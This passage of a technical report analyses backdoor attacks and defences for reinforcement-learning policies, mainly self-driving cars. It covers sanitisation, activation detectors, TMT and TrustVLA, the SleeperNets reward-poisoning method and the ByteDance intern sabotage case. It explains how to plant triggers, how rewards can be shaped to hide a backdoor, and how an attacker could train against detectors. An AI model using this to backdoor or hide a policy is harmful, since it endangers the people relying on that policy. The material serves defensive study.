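The number of clean samples the user needs rises steeply with how far ahead the policy has to look. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks (1 − γ)⁴ from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, so the user needs 10,000 times as many samples if the other terms stay fixed. But the largest possible return also grows, from 10 to 100, so a user who wants the same percentage accuracy can accept a tenfold larger ε and needs only 100 times as many samples.

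More data doesn't shrink the square-root term, whose multiplier rises from 100L to 10,000L. Because no policy can lose more than the largest possible return, the guarantee is empty at a discount factor of 0.99 unless L times the square root of the discarded variance is below 0.01. That discount factor isn't extreme for driving, since it corresponds to looking about ten seconds ahead for a policy that makes ten decisions a second.

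Sanitising also becomes harder as observations get larger. Bharti and colleagues' abstract gives a requirement proportional to D, but the full theorem multiplies D by d, which tends to be larger for richer observations. The calculation takes time proportional to D³ at the start and D² at every step. A single high-definition colour image contains about 6.2 million numbers, so a full projection matrix for it would have about 39 trillion entries. A carmaker would have to shrink the images or apply the method to a compressed description of the scene. Even for a small game screen, Vyas and colleagues found that sanitising took several days, longer than training the policy.

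### Results on Boxing and Breakout

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games, using policies that they had backdoored themselves with poisoned rewards, much as in TrojDRL.

| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy receives | 32 bytes of game memory | Four screens of 84 × 84 pixels |
| Numbers in each state (D) | 32 | 28,224 |
| Directions kept (d) | 24 | About 20,000 |
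| Trigger | An unused byte set to 255 | A 6 × 6 pixel square at the top left |
| Triggered behaviour | Approaches the opponent and doesn't fight back | Stops moving and loses lives |
| Clean samples tried | 1 to 24 | 2,048 to 36,864 |
| Result with enough samples | Recovers its clean performance | Recovers its clean performance |

In both games, the sanitised policy's score rose with the number of clean samples until it matched the score without a trigger. Each average comes from only 20 games, but the difference between a defended and an undefended policy was large.

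But the triggers suit the defence very well. The Boxing byte is always zero in clean play, so its variance is zero and removing it leaves clean play unchanged. The Breakout square is in a part of the picture where the game never draws one. These experiments confirm that the method works when its main assumption holds, but they give little evidence of how often it would hold.

Bharti and colleagues also show that d is hard to choose. Scores fell when d was too small, because the projection discarded information that the policy needed, and when d was too large, because the projection let the trigger through. They recommend looking for a sharp drop in the variances, which came after direction 24 in Boxing and near direction 20,000 in Breakout. They could confirm these choices because they had the trigger. A real user, without the trigger, could tell if d were too small, because the policy would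 do worse in clean tests, but could not tell if d were too large.

The theorem requires independent samples, so Bharti and colleagues took only one state from each game. They used 32,768 samples to choose d in Breakout. Collecting that many from one car, with one sample per ten-minute drive, would take about 228 days of continuous driving. The researchers also found that about twice as many correlated states worked equally well in these games. Those would take far less driving to collect, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

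*Plan2Cleanse* includes an independent test of the defence, using 12,000 clean steps. In Pong, where the policy scored 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing it, the backdoored policy averaged 0.03 when the trigger appeared and 0.97 once sanitised. In Breakout, the defence raised the average from 16.3 to 21.5, against 22.9 for the same policy with no trigger and no defence, so it recovered about 78% of the score lost to the trigger. Sanitising also lowered the clean scores, by 3% in Pong and 6% in Breakout. A user has that loss of performance on every drive, whether or not the policy has a backdoor.

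### When the trigger is partly inside the safe subspace

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as the main assumption fails. They applied the same defence to simulated controllers for mobile phone networks, which operators may buy ready-trained from outside vendors. Each state contained 160 numbers (eight measurements, such as signal strength and error rate, at each of 20 time steps), and the defence kept 20 directions. They tested versions of four published attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL, which poisons only the steps where a wrong action matters most, and Q-Incept, which adds false experience to the replay buffer.

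When the triggers were forced to lie entirely in E⊥, the defence recovered all the lost return in every case, with as few as eight clean states. The triggers were then allowed to alter the measurements that the controller relies on, as a real attacker would probably want. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce clean observations, was also tested because it can learn curved patterns that a projection cannot.

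| Attack | Share of the trigger in E⊥ | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

Removing part of a trigger did not restore performance proportionately. With two-thirds of the SleeperNets trigger gone, the controller was still close to useless. An obvious alarm, based on how far each observation lies from the safe subspace, did little better than guessing for these three attacks, and triggered observations sometimes looked more normal than clean ones.

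The autoencoder's results suggest that the weakness lies in linear projection and that cleaning the inputs can still work. However, the autoencoder needs clean training data and lacks Bharti and colleagues' guarantee. These experiments also used controllers with only two possible actions, so the high recovery figures may not carry over to driving.

An attacker who knows about the projection can choose a trigger that lies entirely within the safe subspace, as Vyas and colleagues did with a missing tile in Breakout.

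### Which assumptions a carmaker could verify

No real driving policy is optimal on clean states, but the result does not depend heavily on that assumption. The proof begins by replacing the optimal return with the downloaded policy's own return in a clean environment. If the policy is merely good, the same argument shows that the sanitised version will perform nearly as well as the original did without triggers, a level that a carmaker can measure.

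The limits on the size of states are also easy to accept, because a camera only outputs values within a fixed range. The defender can estimate the gap g from the clean samples.

The smoothness assumption is harder to rely on. It holds for any network built from standard components, because such a network has some finite L, but L may be enormous, and it appears in both parts of the guarantee. A carmaker with the weights could calculate an upper limit on L, but one with a sealed product would have to guess it from the policy's behaviour. Sampling that behaviour can miss a sharp change that the attacker has placed in situations that never arise in clean driving. The attacker also has a reason to make L large, because a larger L allows smaller triggers.

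A defender cannot verify that triggers lie in E⊥ by testing the policy, because the assumption concerns what the attacker will do later. The assumption is also doubtful for driving. In the Breakout experiment, the trigger covered pixels that hardly change in clean play. A camera on a moving car has few such pixels, since the patch of image that now shows a sticker might have shown a hedge or a lorry a minute ago. The sticker could still form a combination of pixel values that clean driving never produces, but its displacement would probably lie partly inside the safe subspace, and Uddin and colleagues' results show how quickly the defence then fails.

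The sticker's appearance also changes as the car approaches. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out that visual triggers are sensitive to viewpoint, distance and lighting, which they regard as a difficulty for the attacker. This sensitivity is also a difficulty for the defender, because each version of the sticker is a different displacement, and the guarantee requires all of them to lie in E⊥.

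### Whether a test drive is free of triggers

Bharti and colleagues consider it realistic to obtain clean samples because a user who distrusts a policy "can test drive the car for a few days in an enclosed driving facility". They list the need for clean interactions and the restriction on triggers as limitations of the method.

The defence could fail if even one sample assumed to be clean contains the trigger. In the experiments, Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰. If one of the 24 Boxing samples had contained the trigger, the variance along the trigger's direction would have been about 255²/24, or 2,700, so the method would have classed that direction as safe and let the trigger through. A stricter cut-off helps in some cases. Uddin and colleagues kept only the 20 strongest directions, and the defence still removed triggers confined to E⊥ when 10%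 of the supposedly clean samples contained triggers. But for the BadRL trigger in the table above, the contamination reduced recovery from 99.9% to zero.

If the trigger appeared during the test drive, it might cause a crash, and the user would then have good reason to reject the policy. A backdoor with a mild or delayed effect is more dangerous, such as the step that earns 1 and forfeits 99. Nobody would remove a recording of that drive from the clean data, because nothing in it would look wrong.

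A bare enclosed track with no signs, stickers or other vehicles rules out many triggers. But the theorem assumes clean samples from the environment where the car will later drive. If the track has no cyclists, the directions in which cyclists change the image may be missing from the estimated safe subspace, and the projection could then remove part of a real cyclist from the image. A track realistic enough to avoid this would need traffic, road signs, bad weather and pedestrians, and each addition would make the user less sure that no trigger was present.

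Testing on public roads exposes a driving policy to varied traffic but does not guarantee that a backdoor's trigger will appear. Chen and colleagues trained simulated driving policies with backdoors that respond to the movements of other cars. In one example, two cars overtake the victim at the same time, and the victim suddenly turns left. The attackers' cars drive safely and inconspicuously. Two cars could overtake in the same way by chance on a motorway, and a test driver would have no reason to record it.

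Collecting more samples makes a chance encounter with a trigger more likely. If a trigger appears by accident in one drive out of 100,000, the chance of meeting it at least once in 32,768 drives is about 28%. The trigger would enter the calculation only if the user kept a state in which it was visible, so the risk is below 28% for a user who keeps one state per drive. Keeping many states from each drive saves money but raises that risk.

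A simulator is cheaper and easier to control than a track, but a user who distrusts the provider would need a simulator from another source. NVIDIA, for example, offers a driving simulator and open datasets alongside the Alpamayo weights.

### Later defences and the clean environment

Later work has done more to widen the range of triggers a defence can detect than to reduce its need for clean data. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) assumes the defender has a sealed policy and a clean environment. The defender records 20,000 episodes, fits a statistical model to the policy's normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when a step departs from it. The method covers both pixel triggers and triggers made of an opponent's moves. Against Q-Incept, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a car making ten decisions a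 second would raise roughly one false alarm every second, so it could not simply hand control to the driver at each alarm.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, also assume a user who can only download the policy and can't retrain it. Their method looks for persistent changes in the policy's action probabilities compared with clean runs. When it finds them in a single-agent task, it can substitute the most common action at the same time step in the clean runs. This makes sense in a game that always starts the same way, but what a car usually did 40 seconds into earlier drives is a poor guide to what it should do now.

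*Plan2Cleanse* needs no clean data. It searches for inputs that make the policy perform badly and watches for them during use. When it recognises one, it chooses a replacement action by simulating what would happen next. In games with the trigger present, it scored 0.95 in Pong and 20.5 in Breakout, close to the scores of Bharti and colleagues' defence. It left clean performance unchanged because it intervenes only when it recognises a trigger. But the user needs a way to score bad behaviour and a simulator accurate enough to plan with, and each intervention in Pong took about 1,000 simulated steps. A carmaker using this method would no longer have to prove that a test track contains no trigger, but would have to simulate traffic quickly and accurately while the car is moving.

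## A malicious employee at the trainer, and a user who has only the finished policy

An honest company can deliver a backdoored policy if one of its employees is dishonest. Vyas and colleagues studied this case in 2024 from the position of an end user, such as the owner of a self-driving car. Their example is the stickered stop sign, with an insider changing the rewards. Their threat model makes these assumptions:

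| | Question | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Aim | A large fall in the policy's return when the trigger appears |
| Attacker | Access during training | Can change the training environment and the reward function |
| Attacker | Access at deployment | Can make the trigger appear on purpose |
| Attacker | Knowledge | Chooses the trigger and the triggered behaviour, and alone knows them |
| Defender | Weights | Has them, along with the network's architecture |
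| Defender | Training data | Has none |
| Defender | Clean environment | Has the original environment, unmodified |
| Defender | Computing power | Can't retrain the policy or run an expensive defence during use |

The user also doesn't know whether the policy has a backdoor. Most policies presumably don't, so the user needs a defence that can run all the time on a policy that is probably clean.

### Triggers that belong to the scene

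Vyas and colleagues think a user is unlikely to spot the trigger before the policy reacts to it, because the user doesn't know what to look for and a careful attacker will choose one that fits the surroundings. They call this an in-distribution trigger. Its elements could plausibly occur in the environment, but the trigger itself almost never occurs by chance, and the attacker can stage it.

The idea of in-distribution triggers comes from *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021). A trigger is in-distribution if it is a pattern found in observations that the environment can produce, and "simple" if it is not. The grey square that TrojDRL adds to an Atari screen is a simple trigger, because the game never draws one. In Breakout, an in-distribution trigger could be the ball reaching a particular place at a particular speed and angle.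 Ashcraft and Karra expected such triggers to be harder to detect, since detection methods usually look for anomalies.

In-distribution triggers are also easier to use. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may have to insert an out-of-distribution trigger between the camera and the network, and few attackers have that access. Anyone who can move objects around can stage an in-distribution trigger. In one of the paper's simulations, a small three-wheeled car has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one among moving blocks. The trigger is two blocks that stay at chosen angles to the car. Backdoored policies reached the green circle in 98% of ordinary episodes and drove to the red one in 98% of triggered episodes.

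In-distribution triggers have drawbacks for the attacker too. The trigger may occur by accident during the victim's tests and expose the backdoor. Policies can also have trouble learning to respond to it. In a grid with randomly placed lava squares, only 99 of 741 poisoned policies learned to respond to the trigger at least 95% of the time, although all 496 clean policies learned the ordinary task to that standard. In the simulation with the wandering blocks, 239 of 240 poisoned policies succeeded, so the difficulty depends heavily on the task. In a third task, policies also misbehaved when they saw patterns that resembled the trigger, until Ashcraft and colleagues added such patterns to the clean part of the training. An employee with access to a large company's computers could keep retraining after many failed attempts and do this extra training.

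### A missing tile in Breakout

Vyas and colleagues first tested an in-distribution trigger against Bharti and colleagues' defence, which removes from each observation the directions that hardly vary in clean play. Their trigger was a gap in the wall of tiles in Breakout. They otherwise copied TrojDRL's strong attack, which also overrides the policy's actions during training. Their attacker therefore had slightly more access than the threat model lists.

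The defence worked against a plain square in the corner of the screen but failed against the missing tile. The policy's score did not recover as the number of clean samples increased, and it improved only slightly when the defence kept more than 25,000 directions. The likely reason is that tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so the pixels where they stand vary a lot and the projection preserves them.

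The missing tile is an awkward example of an in-distribution trigger, because Vyas and colleagues say the game's rules make a missing tile practically impossible. That would make it a simple trigger by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. The result still counts against the projection, which depends only on how much the pixels vary, not on which arrangements of tiles can occur. A defence that learned the possible arrangements, such as the autoencoder Uddin and colleagues tested, might catch this trigger.

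Running the projection may take less time than the several days Vyas and colleagues needed. Yu and colleagues timed the same defence at 2.2 hours on a recent graphics card, although they prepared it with only ten episodes of clean play. About 1.3 of those hours went on playing 1,000 test episodes, which took 14 minutes without the defence. A user can shorten the preparation by collecting fewer samples, but playing with the defence would still take more than five times as long as playing without it.

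### Neurons that react to a cross of lava

Vyas and colleagues then examined the policy's activations, the numbers that its neurons output. They reasoned that if a policy has learned a special response to a trigger, some of its activations should be unusual when the trigger appears, even if the scene looks ordinary.

They tested this in a small grid world designed by Ashcraft and Karra. The agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains an extra line of three lava squares. The layout changes every episode, and the agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side. The trigger is a plus sign, formed when the extra line crosses the river, and it makes a backdoored agent walk into the lava. In Ashcraft and Karra's original experiment, the backdoored agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 ordinary episodes and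 walked into the trigger in 94 of 100 episodes that contained it.

Vyas and colleagues trained one benign policy and one backdoored policy over 60 million frames. The backdoored policy received the same reward for walking into the cross as for reaching the goal. Both policies succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free episodes, so a user could not have told them apart by success rate.

The researchers then recorded the activations of 256 neurons in the backdoored policy's actor network, the part that chooses actions. They took 3,682 samples from 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 3,219 samples from 1,000 episodes with the trigger. They compared each neuron's activations in the two sets using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than in the other, and found that some neurons differed significantly (p < 0.05).

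This comparison is weak evidence of a backdoor. A green square and a cross of lava are different scenes, so neurons in a policy without a backdoor would probably react differently to them too. With 256 tests at the 5% level, about 13 neurons would appear significant even if none differed. Showing the same cross to the benign policy would help separate a reaction to the backdoor from a reaction to an unusual scene.

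### A detector built from clean episodes

The detector that Vyas and colleagues built is a better test, because it compares triggered episodes with ordinary ones. It requires no examples of the trigger and very little computing power:

1. Run the policy for 10,000 trigger-free episodes and record its activations.
2. Set a normal range for each neuron, such as from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of its recorded values.
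3. During use, count the activations that fall outside their normal range.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, flag the episode as abnormal.

They tried nine versions of the normal range, each with 80 thresholds. The best version, which used the 2nd and 98th percentiles, caught 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones, with an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines the share of triggered episodes caught with the share of alarms that are real.) The paper gives the best AUC as 0.96 in the introduction but 0.98 in the results. (AUC is the probability that a random triggered episode looks more abnormal than a random clean one.)

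It is also unclear how many neurons the detector used, since the paper mentions both 64 and 256. The number affects where the threshold should be. Each neuron's range runs from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, so it is outside that range in 4% of clean samples. On average, a clean sample therefore has between two and three neurons out of range if the detector used 64, or about ten if it used 256.

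The researchers needed triggered episodes to find the best of 720 possible detectors (nine ranges times 80 thresholds), but the user in their threat model has none. That user could choose a threshold that gives 3% false alarms on clean episodes, but could not check which range catches the most triggers, so the 92% figure is somewhat optimistic. The choice of range may not matter much, though, because most of the nine versions had an AUC above 0.95.

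Timing is a bigger worry, because an alarm is useful only if it comes before the harm, and the reported figures are for whole episodes. The researchers collected only about three samples per triggered episode, which suggests the agent reaches the lava very soon after seeing the cross. A detector in a car might have equally little time.

### One triggered drive in 10,000

A 3% false-alarm rate sounds low, but triggers are rare. Suppose that the trigger appears in one drive out of 10,000 and that the detector performs as well on the road as it did in the grid. Over 10,000 drives, it would raise about 0.03 × 9,999, or 300, false alarms, and would have a 92% chance of catching the one real trigger. The share of alarms that are real is

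$$\frac{0.92}{0.92 + 0.03 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.003$$

or about one in 330. The F1 score of 0.94 hides this because it corresponds to a test in which half the episodes contain the trigger. At one triggered drive in 10,000, the same detector would have an F1 score of about 0.006.

The group's blog post about the work, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (Bentham's Gaze), suggests that a car could hand control to its driver when the detector raises an alarm. An owner who made two trips a day would get about 22 false alarms a year and meet the trigger once in 14 years. By then, the owner might well have learned to ignore the alarm or turned it off. A sudden handover can also be dangerous.

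The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 clean drives for half of all alarms to be real. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 30,000 clean drives without an alarm, three times as many episodes as Vyas and colleagues used to build the detector.

The detector could be more useful to a carmaker than to a driver. If the carmaker collected recordings from its fleet, the detector would narrow 10,000 drives to about 300 for engineers to review. That would not prevent the first crash, but it might help them find the trigger before a second one.

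### Whether a car owner has the original environment

In the lava experiment, the original environment is a small program that anyone can run. A driving policy's original environment might be a private simulator, years of recorded traffic, or both. In a later paper, Vyas and colleagues observe that the configurations and data generators for safety-critical systems often remain private, and give the training set-up for Baidu's Apollo driving software as an example. They were explaining why an outside attacker would struggle to poison the training, but the same secrecy would also keep a car owner from using the original environment.

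The owner of a car sold as a sealed product also couldn't read the network's activations, which the detector requires. A carmaker that buys a policy from a trainer fits the threat model much better, if its contract gives it the weights and a simulator. But if the employee added the trigger to the standard copy of the simulator, the trainer could unknowingly give the carmaker the altered simulator.

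Even a genuine original environment may contain triggers. Ashcraft and Karra define an in-distribution trigger as something the environment can produce by itself. The lava world places its hazards at random, so the trigger, a cross, can form by chance. The researchers knew to keep crosses out of their 10,000 clean episodes, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't filter it out.

The activation detector should tolerate a little of this contamination. Suppose a neuron's activation rises sharply when the trigger appears. Its 98th percentile will stay near the normal level as long as triggered samples make up less than 2% of the recording. Above 2%, the normal range expands to include the neuron's response to the trigger, and the detector no longer flags it. A trigger rare enough to be useful to an attacker would normally appear in well under 2% of samples, unless someone had tampered with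 the environment.

A single owner could not collect 10,000 clean drives before using the car, because at ten minutes each they would take about 69 days of continuous driving.

### Runtime detection for robot policies

Newer detectors apply the same idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *TrustVLA* and *TMT*, both from 2026, assume a defender much like the one in Vyas and colleagues' threat model. This defender can read the network's internal values and collect clean runs but has no examples of the trigger.

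*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small region of the image that causes abnormal internal values. If covering the region returns the values to normal, the defence paints over it and lets the robot continue. In one set of simulated tests, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 7%, and the robot did its ordinary tasks about as well as before. But Fu and colleagues say they can't guarantee recovery when the trigger can't be separated from objects the task involves. The lava cross seems to be such a trigger, since the agent has to see lava to avoid it.

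*TMT* (2026) concerns robots that meet new tasks after the defender has built the detector. The detector has two parts, and either can raise an alarm. One learns what the data entering the main network normally looks like, given the robot's previous call to the policy. The other learns how the network's internal values normally change from one layer to the next, then monitors one pair of layers for unexpected changes.

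The researchers built the detector from clean runs of three simulated household tasks and tested it on others. They also ran TrustVLA's detection method on the same attacks:

| Attack | Trigger | What the robot does | Caught by TMT | TMT false alarms | Caught by TrustVLA | TrustVLA false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | Fails the task | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
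| GoBA | A particular box | Picks up the box instead | 83.4% | 8.57% | 18% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | A red dot and the word "carefully" | Opens its gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TMT raises the most false alarms for GoBA, which is also the attack most like an in-distribution trigger, since a box is an ordinary object and the robot's movements remain sensible. If one run in 10,000 were triggered, the rates in the table would give about 57 false alarms per real trigger for BadVLA and 857 for GoBA. TMT usually raised the alarm almost immediately for these two attacks, but for DropVLA the policy chose new movements between five and six more times, on average, before the alarm.

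In one demonstration of GoBA, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of putting a carrot in a pot as instructed. In a test with a real robot arm, TMT caught every GoBA run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms, but with at most 60 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. A much simpler method, which looks for unusual robot positions and movements, did equally well on the arm but caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs in the main simulation.

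TMT also assumes that an attack will first appear on a familiar task, because it must flag a suspicious run there and confirm it statistically before it can choose which pair of layers to monitor. Until then, only the part that checks incoming data is ready to use. On new tasks, that part alone caught 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs, so an attacker who first used the trigger on an unfamiliar task would probably succeed. For a car, the equivalent might be a first attack on a kind of road missing from the clean data.

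*TMT* also includes a repair method, which raised the robot's success rate in triggered runs from almost zero to more than 92%. The method retrains the policy on matching scenes with and without the trigger, so it can't help a user who can't retrain and doesn't know the trigger.

### An attacker who trains against the detector

All these detectors rely on the backdoor leaving a visible trace in the network's activations or outputs. An employee who knows which detector the user will run could build the same one, since it requires only the policy and some clean episodes. The employee could then continue training with a penalty for any activation that leaves its normal range when the trigger is present. This requires slightly more access than changing the environment and rewards, but an employee who can change those might well be able to edit the training code too.

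Vyas and colleagues did not test their detector against such an attacker, and neither did *TMT*. Fu and colleagues say their defence should stop the robot safely in this case if it can, but they don't promise recovery. Yu and colleagues, whose detector looks for changes in a policy's action probabilities, leave attackers who minimise those changes to future work. Guo and colleagues' experience with PolicyCleanse suggests that evasion may make a backdoor less effective, but their detector looked for low rewards, which an attacker can't avoid while making a policy fail badly. The same may not hold for detectors that look at activations, because a network can often produce the same action from many different patterns of activation.

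An existing attack may evade the lava-grid detector. When Vyas and colleagues edit a finished policy's weights, a single neuron in each layer carries the signal from the trigger to the action. The detector counts abnormal activations, and one extra would hardly change a count that averages about ten out of 256 on clean data. The trigger might still disturb enough other neurons to raise an alarm, and a rule that measured how much each neuron's activation changed could do better than a count. Vyas and colleagues recommend activation analysis as a promising defence, but they tested their attack against two other defences, so nobody knows whether the lava-grid detector would catch it.

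## An intruder or insider in the organisation's own training pipeline

A carmaker that trains its own driving policy owns the data, the simulator and the training machines, so it doesn't have to trust a contractor or a model downloaded from a stranger. An attacker can still reach those machines by stealing an engineer's password, corrupting a software library or taking a job at the company. SleeperNets, a 2024 attack by Rathbun and colleagues, shows how much such an attacker could do by changing only a small part of the policy's training data.

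### Editing episodes after they finish

SleeperNets assumes the intruder on the training machine described earlier, who can read everything but alters observations and rewards in only a limited share of steps, called the poisoning budget. Training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the policy acts in the simulator one step at a time. In the outer loop, the training algorithm uses the finished episodes to update the policy. TrojDRL works in the inner loop, so the attacker has to decide whether to add the trigger, and what false reward to give, before anyone knows how the episode will turn out. With SleeperNets, the attacker lets the policy complete an episode normally, then edits the recording before the training algorithm uses it.

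Rathbun and colleagues argue that both kinds of attack need the same access, since an intruder on the machine can reach the finished recordings as easily as the live ones. The outer-loop attacker has more information, because the recording shows what happened after each action. The outer-loop attack is also harder to see. The trigger appears only in the edited recording, so an engineer watching the simulated car on a screen would notice nothing.

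### Two small tasks in which fixed rewards fail

When the trigger is present, TrojDRL gives a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues prove with two small examples that this scheme can fail however large c is.

In one example, the target action ends the episode, while any other action leads to a state called Survive, where the policy can keep earning rewards indefinitely. Suppose that the trigger stays in view, c is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the target action immediately earns 1 and nothing more. Ignoring the trigger once costs 1, but the policy can then take the target action at every later step and collect

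$$-1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = -1 + 9 = 8$$

The best policy therefore ignores the trigger when the attacker wants it to act. Increasing c multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. Rathbun and colleagues say that the attack fails once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5. Their sum counts the first later reward at full value, and discounting it by one step raises the threshold to 2/3. Most policies use a discount factor well above both thresholds.

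The other example shows a loss of stealth. A policy can reach a finish line by a fast route or by a slow route that takes one more step. The fast route is better in the honest task. But if the attacker adds the trigger to a share β of all steps, and the policy has learned to collect +c each time, every extra step is worth an extra βc on average. If the prize for finishing is R, the slow route becomes better when

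$$\beta c > (1-\gamma)R$$

Rathbun and colleagues set R equal to c, so the condition becomes γ > 1 − β. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, that requires a discount factor above 0.995, which is high but not unheard of. Larger false rewards make the problem much more common. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same poisoning rate, a false reward just over twice the prize would make the policy dawdle. The client would then see an oddly slow policy even with no trigger present.

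### Rewards that adapt to the rest of the episode

SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting each false reward to what follows it. When the trigger is present, the reward for action a is

$$R'(s, a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the policy takes the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state s′, which is all the reward the policy can expect afterwards. The training algorithm adds γV(s′) back when it computes the return, so the two cancel and only the 1 or 0 remains.

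In the stickered stop sign example, the rest of the drive might be worth 50 points if the car stops and 40 if it drives through, because of the risk of a collision (these numbers are invented). The attacker records a reward of 0 − 50 = −50 for stopping and 1 − 40 = −39 for driving through. Adding the value of the rest of the drive gives returns of 0 and 1, so driving through has the higher return. This would still be true if the collision risk were ten times as high, since the attacker would subtract that loss as well.

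The stickered junction is now worth at most 1 point to the policy, compared with about 50 for the same junction without a sticker, so the policy might learn to avoid any road that could lead to it. To prevent this, the attacker raises the reward for the step just before the trigger by the difference, about 49 points. The approach to the junction then looks as valuable as it would in training without the attack.

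Rathbun and colleagues use these two corrections to prove that a policy's value in every untriggered state is the same as in the honest task, and that its value in a triggered state equals its probability of taking the target action. A policy is therefore optimal in the altered task only if it always takes the target action when triggered and otherwise drives as well as possible. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that training finds an optimal policy. They say the attack can still work if the trigger does occur naturally, as long as it is rare during training.

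The attacker needs the finished recording because they don't know the true value of each state. For each step it edits, SleeperNets adds up the discounted rewards that followed and uses the total as an estimate of the state's value. Any one estimate may be far off, but the estimates are right on average.

### Results in six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with versions of TrojDRL and BadRL that also don't change the policy's actions. They trained three policies for each combination of attack and settings. To measure success, they added the trigger to every step of an ordinary episode and calculated the probability of the target action.

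| Task | Poisoning budget | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | BadRL success | Normal return kept by SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Qbert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
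| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |

In Highway Merge, the car should move left to make room for a vehicle joining the motorway, and the trigger makes it move right. Rathbun and colleagues think the older attacks did worst here because moving right is so likely to cause a collision. The fixed bonus in those attacks has to outweigh the loss from the crash, whereas SleeperNets removes that loss from the calculation.

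The paper's headline claim of success at poisoning rates below 0.05% applies to the budgets for the two Atari games and Bitcoin trading, but not to those for the three vehicle tasks. The attack also stops poisoning whenever its success rate reaches 100%, so the final poisoning rates were sometimes far lower than the budget, including 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. Highway Merge was the only task where SleeperNets did not end up with a much lower poisoning rate than the other attacks. In a separate test on that task, a budget of 0.1% produced the target action only 1.1% of the time, while 0.25% produced it 95.1% of the time. For a policy that makes ten decisions a second, 0.25% is one altered step every 40 seconds. TrojDRL needed ten times that budget to exceed 90% success, and the policy then lost 11% of its normal return.

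The perfect scores are also the best results from several settings. In Car Racing, Rathbun and colleagues tried six combinations of reward size and correction strength, and four succeeded less than 75% of the time. An intruder can't make a carmaker repeat its training run until the attack works. An insider with a copy of the simulator could test settings on a smaller version first, but an outsider who had just broken in might have to guess them.

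The environment could not produce any of the triggers, such as a small checkerboard at the top of the image or laser readings showing four objects in a world that contains one. An attacker would have to insert most of them into the car's sensor data after deployment. The tasks were small, and many experiments could finish in a few hours without a graphics card. The experiments show that an intruder needs to change very little, but not how much they would have to change to backdoor a commercial driving policy.

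Rathbun and colleagues say the attack's main limitation is the size of its false rewards. In the stop-sign example, most steps earn about 1 point, so rewards of −39 and +49 would stand out, and a defender who scanned for extreme rewards might find them. The researchers also recommend isolating training machines from other systems and watching for attacks during training.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

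The best-documented case of an insider interfering with model training took place at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and then sued him. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that Tian tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance said that official projects and other business were unaffected. Social media posts described by Fortune (2024) put the damage at up to $10 million, which ByteDance called a serious exaggeration.

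ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. According to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court of first instance rejected both requests but ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. According to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg reviewed a copy of the ruling and reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his pay. Tian, however, says the 500,000 yuan itself equals three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs.

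Tian admits interfering with training but describes something fairly minor. In an October 2026 podcast, he said another intern had been taking colleagues' computing power and stopping their programs. He had ChatGPT write a program that stopped or froze that intern's jobs, and used it about five times in ten days.

Former colleagues responded with a much more serious account, which several of them signed by name. They say the interference began in March 2024, lasted until the end of July and affected two projects, an image generator called LlamaGen and a video generator called Goku. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) sets out their technical claims and cautions that they come from one side of the dispute. By this account:

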